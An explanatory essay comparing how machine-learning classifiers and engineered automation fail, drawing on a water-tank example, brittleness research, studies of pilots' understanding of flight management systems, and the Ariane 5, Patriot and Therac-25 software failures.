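# How the failures of machine-learning systems differ from those of engineered automation

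## What is a failure profile, and what would make one predictable?

A failure profile describes where a system fails, how often, how visibly and how repeatably. Suppose two lifts each stop between floors about once a month but have different failure profiles. One stops only when the mains voltage dips, so its owner can fit a better power supply. The other stops in no pattern that anyone can find, so its owner can only wait for it to happen again. Profiles matter most to a system's overseer, the person, team or institution responsible for noticing and correcting its failures.

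Developers build automated systems in two different ways. In engineered automation, people write the behaviour down as rules, control laws or code to meet a specification, a document that sets out what the system must do. Railway signalling, autopilots and reactor protection systems were developed this way. In a 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical systems, the US National Academies count such systems among the most dependable that engineers have ever built. A learned system gets its behaviour from data instead. Its developers gather examples, and a machine-learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the examples. Nobody fully specifies the correct output. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists this use of training data in place of a detailed specification among the new problems for safety engineers, along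 with the uncertainty of the results and the difficulty of explaining them.

### A tank and a street camera

An example is a water tank five metres deep, with a sensor in the lid that measures the water level by bouncing sound off the surface. The specification has four rules: the inlet valve opens when the level falls below two metres, closes when it rises above four, and otherwise stays as it is, and an alarm sounds at any reading below zero or above five. The specification also lists the conditions under which the rules hold: clean water, a temperature between 5 and 40 °C, and an inflow of at most 50 litres a second. A programmer implements this in a few lines of code, and a reviewer can check the code against the specification line by line.

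Now take an image classifier that marks each photograph from a street camera as containing a pedestrian or not. Its developers collected 50,000 photographs, people labelled them, and a training procedure adjusted a neural network until its outputs matched nearly all the labels. The developers then tested it on another 10,000 photographs they had held back, and it misclassified 200.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, doubt that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Human categories are hard to define by necessary and sufficient conditions alone, and people also need examples. A rule that looks for upright figures with two legs would miss a wheelchair user or a man carrying a mattress, and each correction to the rule tends to need another exception.

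The two designs also differ in when the machine's response is determined. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) illustrates this with automatic braking. In conventional braking software, the designer decides at design time how the system will respond to each radar and speed reading, and testers can check that the code carries out those decisions. With a learned system, the designer has made no explicit decision about the particular case, and the response is determined in use, after testing and certification.

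### Inputs, envelopes and error rates

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let x stand for an input, and read "input" broadly, as the whole situation that the system meets. For the tank, x includes the water and whatever is floating on it as well as the number that the sensor sends. Let f(x) be the output that the system gives and c(x) the correct output, the one that the task requires. The failure region F is the set of inputs on which the two disagree:

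F = {x : f(x) ≠ c(x)}

The operating envelope E is the set of conditions for which people designed and tested the system. P is the distribution of inputs met in use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, and P(F) is the probability that an input drawn from P lands in F. That probability is the error rate. (Where a system's output involves chance, an input has some probability of failure instead of lying simply inside or outside F.)

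P(F) depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of daytime photographs and 10% of night-time ones. On a street where one photograph in ten is taken at night, the error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. At a depot where six in ten are taken at night, the rate is 6.4%, even though the region F is the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build a method on this arithmetic. They divide the input space into many small cells, estimate the classifier's reliability in each, and weight the cells by how often the application's inputs fall in them. The reliability of conventional software also depends on its surroundings. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from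 one site to another, so a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment.

An error rate that seems low per input can also mean many failures an hour. Lohn calculated that a system classifying ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the least demanding hourly target he gives for aviation software. At that speed, a classifier with a 2% error rate makes 720 mistakes an hour.

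### What stands in for the envelope

In the engineered ideal, F lies wholly outside E and the overseer has a written specification of E, so the overseer only has to keep the system inside its envelope. Suppose someone pumps soapy water into the tank, and a metre and a half of thick foam settles on one metre of water. The sensor measures to the top of the foam and reads 2.5 metres, so the inlet valve stays shut even though the water is low enough that it should open. The code does what its author intended. The system fails because conditions have left the envelope, which makes this a boundary failure, and an engineer could have foreseen it from the words "clean water" in the specification. Real programs fall short of the ideal, since a programmer's mistake can put part of F inside E, but engineers can still aim for it.

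The classifier has no such E, only a training sample, which Salay and Czarnecki argue is a poor substitute. A specification can cover an infinite set of cases. For example, "below two metres, open the valve" covers every level from zero to two. A set of 50,000 photographs covers only 50,000 cases, so it is necessarily incomplete, and it may not even represent future inputs. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half could not be used without a specification, even assuming that engineers could interpret the model's inner workings. According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), developers commonly use a partial specification instead, which defines the training data and the conditions it must cover.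 This constrains the training but does not determine the model's output for a new photograph.

The classifier's failure region may include images of a woman half hidden by a parked van, or a man in a grey coat against a grey wall, even though it classifies thousands of very similar scenes correctly. These failures are scattered among ordinary inputs, and no document specifies which inputs cause them.

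Instead of E, the overseer has only an impression of what the classifier can handle. Someone who has watched it label street scenes correctly for a month will reasonably believe that it handles street scenes. The set of inputs that an overseer reasonably believes a system handles is its apparent domain, which may be much wider than what the developers tested. When the classifier misses the man in the grey coat, that is an in-domain failure, because nothing about the scene would have led a sensible person to expect one. An operator who never read the tank's specification might likewise include soapy water in the tank's apparent domain, but could correct that belief by reading it.

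### Brittleness

People who write about both kinds of system call a system "brittle" if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ slightly from those it was prepared for. The term comes from materials science, where a brittle material breaks instead of bending, and it entered the study of automation through human factors research, the study of how people and machines work together. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid decline or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries. He argues that every system has such boundaries because resources are finite and the world varies. They may be sharp or blurred, fixed or moving, well modelled or misunderstood, and those responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about where they lie. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999), in *Brittle System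 Analysis*, define brittleness as the ratio of a system's level of performance within tolerance to its level outside it. A system that performs very well up to its limit and hardly at all beyond it scores high, but a low score can also mean that a system is mediocre everywhere.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), a study of a flight-planning aid for airlines, lists four sources of brittleness, and the tank can illustrate each. The designer may fail to anticipate a scenario, such as foam. The designer may knowingly use too simple a model to save money or time, for instance by ignoring how long the valve takes to close. The designer may misjudge how the finished system will behave in some situation, as when a valve that opens and shuts quickly sets the water sloshing under the sensor. Or the programmer may implement a sound design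 incorrectly. In every case, a person made or omitted a decision, and someone can in principle go back and find it.

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, extends the word "brittle" to learned vision systems. She calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, such as snow partly covering the lane markings, a branch in front of a traffic sign, or a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident. She attributes this brittleness to how the systems recognise objects. A vision algorithm breaks an image into edges, where light meets dark, and training ties certain recurring patterns of edges to a label. Snow over a lane marking changes the edges, so the pattern no longer matches and recognition fails. A human driver also starts from what is visible, but then uses expectations to fill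 in where the rest of the line must run. Cummings argues that machine learning lacks this ability to reason from expectations.

She is sceptical of the usual remedy, which is to collect more pictures of snow and branches. Every new sensor, and every new condition it has to work in, requires another large collection, and she doubts that the work can practically be finished. Some of her statements are too unqualified to apply to later systems. For example, her claim that a computer cannot read a sign behind a branch was about the systems of 2021. Her examples still bear on the meaning of the word, because snow and foliage are ordinary parts of driving, well inside the apparent domain of a system for roads. "Outside a narrow set of assumptions" therefore no longer means "outside conditions that the overseer could have read about beforehand".

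Lohn disputes the label "brittle" for neural networks. It implies that a system works well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and he doubts both claims. On test images drawn from the same source as the training images, the highly regarded classifiers of 2020 still failed more than once in a hundred attempts, orders of magnitude more often than certified critical systems are allowed to. As the images moved away from the training data, accuracy in his experiments declined gradually.

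Cummings and Lohn can both be right, because Cummings describes single cases and Lohn measures averages. Suppose someone adds fog to a thousand street photographs in ten small steps, and the system's label for each photograph flips from right to wrong at one of those steps. If the flips are spread evenly over the steps, average accuracy falls gradually, even though each label changes abruptly. A manager who watches the monthly figures would call the system robust, but the gradual decline in the average doesn't make a pedestrian in a newly mislabeled photograph any safer.

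### Four things an overseer may want to predict

"Predictable", like "brittle", can mean several things. An overseer may want to know how often the system will fail (the rate), which is P(F); under what conditions it will fail (the boundary), which requires a usable description of F; whether the output now on the screen is wrong (the instance), which depends on whether the present x belongs to F; or whether a failure once seen will recur (repeatability), which depends on what one known member of F reveals about the others. A system's failures can be much more predictable in one of these senses than in another.

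The classifier's failure rate is easier to predict than the tank controller's. The classifier made 200 errors on 10,000 test photographs, so its error rate is 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points, as long as the photographs in use resemble those in the test. The tank controller may be far more reliable without anyone being able to state its failure rate. A one-year trial with no failures hardly distinguishes a controller that fails once in ten years on average from one that fails once in a hundred, because the first would get through the year without failing 90% of the time and the second 99% of the time.

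The boundary, by contrast, is easier to predict for the controller than for the classifier. The engineer can list conditions under which the controller fails, starting with everything the specification excludes. The classifier's operator can say that it does worse at night than by day, which is useful. But the classifier still gets 90% of night photographs right and 1% of daytime ones wrong, so darkness makes failure more likely without marking where F begins.

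With both machines, a failure in an individual case may be easy or hard to detect. The controller sounds its alarm at an impossible reading of six metres, but it can't distinguish 2.5 metres of water and foam from 2.5 metres of water, because both produce the same signal. To detect the foam, somebody has to open the lid, or the designer has to add a second sensor of another type. The classifier may attach a score to its label, say 0.97, and calibration is how closely such scores match the observed accuracy over many cases. A person who looks at the photograph can usually tell at once that the label is wrong, but the classifier is of no use if someone has to check every photograph.

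Repeatability is the traditional strength of software. Littlewood says that a program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. He adds that engineers often struggle to reproduce a failure because it depended on something hard to observe, such as what other programs were doing on the same computer. In conventional code, inputs close to one that causes a failure also tend to cause failures. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, mapped the known defects of two programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor, and all 30 occupied connected regions of the input space. When Bishop fed the programs values that jumped about at random, the chance of failure stayed constant. When the values drifted in small steps, as a water level does, failures bunched: the chance of failure was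 highest just after a failure and fell with every successful cycle, although the overall rate was nearly the same. The programs were simple and many of the faults were large ones that their developers had already caught, so failures in mature software may cluster less. Still, where failures do cluster, an engineer who finds one can look for others among similar inputs.

A classifier whose parameters stay fixed also passes the literal test, since an image file it mislabels will always get the same wrong label. But a street camera never takes the same photograph twice, so the overseer needs to know how the classifier will label similar photographs. Similarity to the human eye is an unreliable guide. Cummings cites researchers who made a vision algorithm mislabel an object by changing a single pixel. They searched for that pixel, so their result does not measure how often ordinary variation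 has the same effect. It does show that an input in F can be indistinguishable, to any person, from one outside it.

The general question is whether the people and institutions that oversee learned systems are better or worse at predicting failures than those that oversee engineered automation. In light of the tank and the street camera, this becomes four separate questions, about rate, boundary, instance and repeatability, and their answers may differ.

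## How does engineered automation fail at the edge of its design?

Every rule in an engineered system depends on assumptions about the sensors that feed it, the values they can report and the situations the system will meet. The system does roughly what its designers intended until one of those assumptions fails. The computer then usually keeps applying the same rule, even though the result no longer suits the situation.

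The water tank shows why this can happen suddenly. Its inlet valve starts to close when the level passes four metres, which leaves a metre of empty space at the top. Suppose the floor of the tank measures one square metre, and the valve takes ten seconds to close and lets water in at the full rate until it shuts. At the specified maximum inflow of 50 litres a second, the water rises another half metre and stops at 4.5 metres. At 90 litres a second it stops at 4.9 metres. At 110 litres a second it would reach 5.1 metres, so the tank overflows. The peak level rises smoothly with the inflow, but an operator who only notices whether the floor is wet sees no failures up to 100 litres a second and an overflow on every fill above that. The designer's safety margin, between 50 and 100 litres a second, prevents overflows but also keeps this operator from noticing that the tank is close to one.

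A control law, which adjusts its output continuously, can also hide how close a system is to the edge of its design. As a hill steepens, a car's cruise control opens the throttle further to hold the speed at 100 km/h. A driver who watches only the speedometer can't tell whether the throttle is 40% or 95% open. Once the throttle is fully open, the controller has saturated, meaning its output can't rise any further, and the car begins to slow if the hill keeps steepening.

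Designers can also program a system to stop when it detects that an assumption has failed. If ice covers the tank's sensor and no echo returns, the controller can shut the valve and sound an alarm. An autopilot can disconnect and leave the crew to fly. Stopping this way is just as abrupt, but the overseer knows about it. Such checks catch only the conditions that someone anticipated, and they still miss foam on the water.

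An engineer could have calculated the overflow limit without filling the tank. One cubic metre of empty space divided by a ten-second closing time gives 0.1 cubic metres, or 100 litres, a second. An engineer can check a program in the same way, by working out what range of inputs each line needs and whether the surroundings could supply anything outside it. In principle, then, people who have the documents and know what to look for can find the boundary of a design by reading. But a specification records only the assumptions that somebody noticed, and everyone can miss one carried over from an older machine, as happened with the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

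### A route planner that took forecasts as certain

Storms often force airline crews to change their route in flight. Smith, McCoy and Layton built a computer aid for this decision and tested it on 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. They wanted to study a common remedy for brittleness, leaving the final decision to a person who can overrule the computer when its advice is bad.

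*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three versions of a flight-planning aid. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer to find the shortest route within them. The automatic version ran this search without being asked and showed a suggested route at the start of each case. Ten pilots used each version, and every pilot worked through the same four cases.

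The search treated the weather forecast as certain, a weakness its designers knew about. If the forecast left a gap between two storms, the search counted a route through the gap as free of bad weather, however likely the storms were to grow. The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to exploit this weakness. The computer first suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might well grow together. A route to the west was more sensible, though it passed through some forecast turbulence near the end.

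One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten with the on-request version and four of ten with the automatic one. We would expect this pattern if bad advice misleads people, but the numbers are small. If the version made no difference, at most one of the eight pilots who chose the eastern route would be in the sketching group about 15% of the time.

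The first case gives much firmer evidence that the advice influenced the pilots. The computer suggested a reasonable route that passed fairly close to a storm on its north side. Nine of ten pilots took it with each of the versions that could suggest routes, but only two of the ten sketching pilots chose it, and six kept further from the storm. In the second case the advice helped. Four of the ten sketching pilots turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while nineteen of the other twenty took the better northern side. The experiment is clear evidence that suggestions change what pilots choose, but weaker evidence of how often a bad suggestion leads to a bad plan.

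In the Cheyenne case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so those who accepted bad advice weren't simply obeying the computer. Several examined the western route, rejected it because of the turbulence, and then accepted the computer's suggestion without checking the weather around it as closely. One of them said in the debriefing that he actually preferred the western route. Sketching had made pilots more careful in the first case because they had to choose each leg separately. They zoomed in on the point where the route turned past the storm and began to consider what would happen if the storm moved. But sketching didn't always lead to a good route. One pilot chose the bad eastern route on his own, leg by leg, and another flew so far around the storm that he burned 24% more fuel than the western route required.

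The designers knew how their search treated a forecast, so they could predict the weather in which it would give bad advice. The pilots saw a coloured line on a map, which looked the same whether or not the forecast was dependable. The experimenters told pilots with the automatic version that the computer had looked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, but this meant only that the forecast showed none along that route.

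The designers understood the program well but were less able to foresee how people would behave when using it. They had predicted that pilots who received automatic suggestions would think less about uncertainty in the weather, and they wrote the Cheyenne case to test this. But they did not anticipate that the same effect would appear in the first case.

### What pilots knew about the systems they flew

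The pilots in that experiment had about an hour and a half of training on an unfamiliar tool, so one might expect them to miss its limits. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, instead studied pilots using the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which many of them worked with on every flight. The system can steer the aircraft along a programmed route, control its climb and descent, and set its engine thrust.

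The system has many modes, settings that determine which rule it follows. In one mode it holds the rate of climb that the pilot has chosen. In another it holds the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. It can also change modes without a command. If a pilot selects too steep a climb, the airspeed starts to fall, and before it gets too low the system switches from holding the climb rate to holding the speed. The designers added this switch to protect the aircraft at the limits of its abilities, but to a pilot who doesn't know about it, the aircraft seems to have stopped following his instructions. Researchers call such an event an automation surprise. The machine has followed its design, so nothing has failed in the engineer's sense, but the operator predicted its behavior wrongly.

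In a survey first published in 1992, Sarter and Woods asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe such surprises. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots sent in 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 about the logic of automatic descents. One crew, for example, had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 and had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why.

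Another 54 reports concerned data that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at the time, and an entry that worked in one aircraft could be invalid in another.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with experiences to report may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages may not hold for the whole airline. To check the pattern another way, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews training for the aircraft over fifteen simulator sessions. The crews learned routine procedures quickly, but even in the late sessions many could not explain how the parts of the system worked together and were unprepared for unusual situations.

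The third study, from 1994, tested pilots' knowledge directly. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the type for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers planned the flight around the difficulties that the survey and the training sessions had revealed, and questioned the pilots during its quieter phases.

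One question was how the pilot would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. During the takeoff run, the autothrottle automatically moves the thrust levers to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back before the aircraft reaches 64 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it moves them forward again. From 64 knots on, the pilot can set them by hand. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of those sixteen realised their omission when the experimenters asked about it, and one of the four who answered correctly did not know why the step was necessary.

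The other results were similar:

| What the experimenters asked | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How to leave the automatic approach mode close to landing | 7 knew no way; 3 knew all three |
| At what height the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 knew |
| What the system does if the commanded climb is too steep | 11 did not know (all 6 trainees, 5 of the 14 experienced pilots) |

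Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks, such as changing a route or setting up a holding pattern. Most of the gaps were in situations that rarely arise.

The pilots were a small group of volunteers, and they described an aborted takeoff rather than performing one. A pilot who felt the levers creep forward might well hold them back, as two of the pilots said they would. But the issue here is whether the person in charge can say beforehand what the system will do, and the pilots' answers showed that they often could not.

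Many pilots also seem to have been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. In the survey, 67% of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that it had modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours. But in the simulator, experience made a major difference on only three tasks. The two studies tested different people, so the comparison is loose, but Sarter and Woods also suspected overconfidence. One pilot told them afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." They attributed the problem partly to everyday flying, in which pilots rely on a few familiar methods that avoid the parts they don't understand and rarely face situations that would correct their misunderstandings. The displays also give little feedback when the system changes its behaviour.

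The problem extended beyond one airline and beyond the first years of the technology. A 1996 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported by Learmount, found that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what automation could do and how it worked. AeroSafety World (2008) quoted a working group of regulators and industry specialists that reported major improvements in design and training. The group also cited incident reports suggesting that crews still had difficulty with these systems.

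Every question that Sarter and Woods put to the pilots had a definite answer, set by the system's design. The experimenters could mark a reply about the 64-knot rule right or wrong because the designers had written that rule. Classical automation is predictable first to the people who write its rules and hold its documents. Operators can predict it only as well as their training, displays and experience allow, and the twenty pilots had learned rather little about the situations in which they would most need to predict it. An airline can at least narrow that gap, because an instructor can explain the 64-knot rule in a minute, and the rule will hold on every takeoff until somebody changes the software.

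## How did Ariane 5, Therac-25 and other conventional systems fail in ordinary use?

The pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested did not know rules that somebody had written deliberately, but the people who write such rules can also be wrong about them. Conventional software has failed, sometimes fatally, in conditions that its developers or owners considered normal, and investigators have traced several of these failures step by step.

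### An old assumption in a new rocket

The Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. It flew normally for about 30 seconds after lift-off, then swerved, broke up and exploded. The European and French space agencies appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a few lines of code that served no purpose in flight.

Ariane 5's main computer steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. It got the rocket's orientation from an inertial reference unit, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Ariane 4, the previous model, used almost the same unit.

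Before a launch, the unit aligns itself. It uses gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find north, which works only while the rocket is standing still. On earlier Arianes, the designers let the alignment program run for 50 seconds after the unit had switched to flight mode, so that the launch team could halt the countdown in the last few seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. As a result, the program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

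The failure then unfolded in five steps:

1. The alignment program calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It held this number in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent enormous values, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large for the 16-bit format, and the conversion caused an error.
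3. The code had no instructions for handling an error at that point, so the unit followed its general rule, which was to report a failure, save a record of it and shut down the processor.
4. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had run the same code on the same motion and shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier.
5. The active unit sent out a pattern of diagnostic data, and the main computer processed it as flight data. It calculated that the rocket was pointing the wrong way and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct an error that did not exist. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, which tore it apart.

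The developers had checked every operation that might cause this kind of error, found seven variables at risk and added protection to four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

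As a result, the unit's tests did not include the trajectory either. The project had planned to use the real units in its simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this change, such as the difficulty of generating precise enough test signals, but concluded that simulations with the real units could have revealed the fault.

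Flight 501 was a boundary failure because the horizontal velocity left the range in which the alignment code was safe, a range that Ariane 4 never exceeded. It was also an in-domain failure because the rocket was flying exactly as planned, and everyone responsible believed that the unit could handle such a flight. The words "clean water" in the tank's specification ruled out foam, but the Board noted that the inertial unit's specification did not state the restrictions that followed from the way the unit was programmed. The Board argued that such a statement should be mandatory for all critical equipment. To find this boundary, someone would have had to compare the code with the planned trajectory, which the specification left out.

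The launch team had no useful warning, because the flight data showed nothing related to the fault until the standby unit stopped, less than three seconds before the rocket began to break up. The failure was easy to reproduce afterwards. Searchers recovered both units around the launch site, and investigators read the saved record of the error from memory. When they ran the unit's software on a computer with the real trajectory, it failed in the same way. The Board reported six and a half weeks after the explosion. It recommended switching off the alignment program at lift-off, making sensors send their best estimates instead of shutting down, and checking every assumption in the flight software about the range of a value. The project had generally treated software as correct until shown to be faulty, and the Board recommended the reverse.

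### A clock that lost a third of a second

Soldiers using the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, also exceeded a limit that nobody had stated clearly. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, attributes the failure to engage to a small error in how the computer converted time.

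Once the Patriot's radar had detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer examined only a limited area, called the range gate, around that point. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the program had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only an approximation.

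GAO's figures match a value for one tenth that stops after 23 binary places. Multiplying 0.1 by 2²³ gives 838,860.8, and dropping the final 0.8 makes each tick of the clock too short by

0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, so the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second covers about 687 metres in that time, which matches the range-gate shift GAO gives. The system could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours, when the shift was only 137 metres.

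The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf, the army put batteries in permanent positions against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. Running continuously for 100 hours was outside the original design, but the crew at Dhahran presumably saw it as normal use of an air defence system.

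This failure was unusually easy to predict. On 11 February the office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli recordings that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, and the office knew that the system lost its target at 50%, which implies a limit of 20 hours. GAO found that officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other users would not run the system for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the conversion in a new version of the software, released on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify a number of hours. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about a minute and a half. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

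The crew seem to have had no sign that anything was wrong. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991) summarises a magazine report that their display never showed the Scud, although that early report attributed the failure to the missile's speed and did not mention the clock. The Israelis attached data recorders, but American commanders chose not to because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

### A quick correction at a keyboard

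The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The most thorough account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits and regulators' files and had little information about how AECL developed the software, so parts of the story remain uncertain.

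The Therac-25 could treat shallow tissue with a beam of electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. The X-ray mode needed about a hundred times as much beam current, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the beam while spreading it evenly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the machine used the X-ray current without the filter in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

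The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the equipment was not in order. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, partly from routines for older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no justification for the figure.

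On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, prepared a Therac-25 to give a man 180 rads of electron treatment on his back. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single dose is about 200.) She typed "x" for X-ray, the usual treatment, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. Because the patient seemed to have received too little, she pressed the key to proceed. He was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. Later simulations indicated that the man, who died five months after the accident, had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.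 The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door.

The overdose resulted from a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the timing of concurrent tasks. Leveson and Turner reconstructed it from AECL's own description, which left some questions open. The program stored the chosen mode in two bytes of shared memory. One task read the first byte and set the strength of the beam, while another read the second byte and moved the turntable. After setting the beam, the first task spent about eight seconds adjusting a series of magnets. The program was supposed to detect any edits to the prescription during this time, but it checked for them only while a flag was on, and it switched that flag off after the first magnet. If the operator changed X-ray to electron after that point and finished before the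 magnets were ready, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software seems not to have checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

The fault occurred under conditions the machine seemed designed to handle, since no specification would exclude an operator who types quickly. The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before it caused an accident. Experience with the machine made the fault more likely to appear, because only a practiced operator could edit fast enough to trigger it. The operator in Tyler had become quicker by making the same correction many times.

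The Therac-25's error messages gave the operator little reason to suspect an overdose. A sheet attached to the machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose that was either too high or too low, but the hospital had no document that explained it, and the operator's display showed an underdose. The machine also stopped so often for harmless reasons that operators learned to carry on. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

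AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the accident and could not reproduce the message. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they told him they knew of no other overdoses, although AECL had already dealt with an apparent one in Ontario. They suggested that the man had received an electric shock, but an outside firm found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave a second man a fatal overdose.

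This time, Hager and the operator worked out what had happened. The operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed, and after much practice Hager could produce Malfunction 54 whenever he wanted. An AECL engineer tried the same steps but couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type faster. The fault was repeatable in principle, as Littlewood says software faults are, but reproducing it at will required knowing that typing speed mattered.

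Users of the Therac-20 then wondered whether their machines had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using a Therac-20, then stopped tripping for months. He traced this to certain unusual ways of editing the settings, and found that the Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance on that machine. The comparison between the two machines resembles a controlled experiment. It also shows that a hardware safeguard can hide a software fault, since years of safe use of the Therac-20 gave little evidence about whether its code was safe to reuse without the circuits.

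A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Before a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a test while it waited for the machine to be ready. Each time, it added one to a counter, and any value other than zero made it check the position of the turntable. The counter was a single byte, which holds only values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, while the turntable was still in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient. The machine fired its full beam with no target in place and nothing to spread it. Leveson and Turner report that AECL made a simple repair by having the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one.

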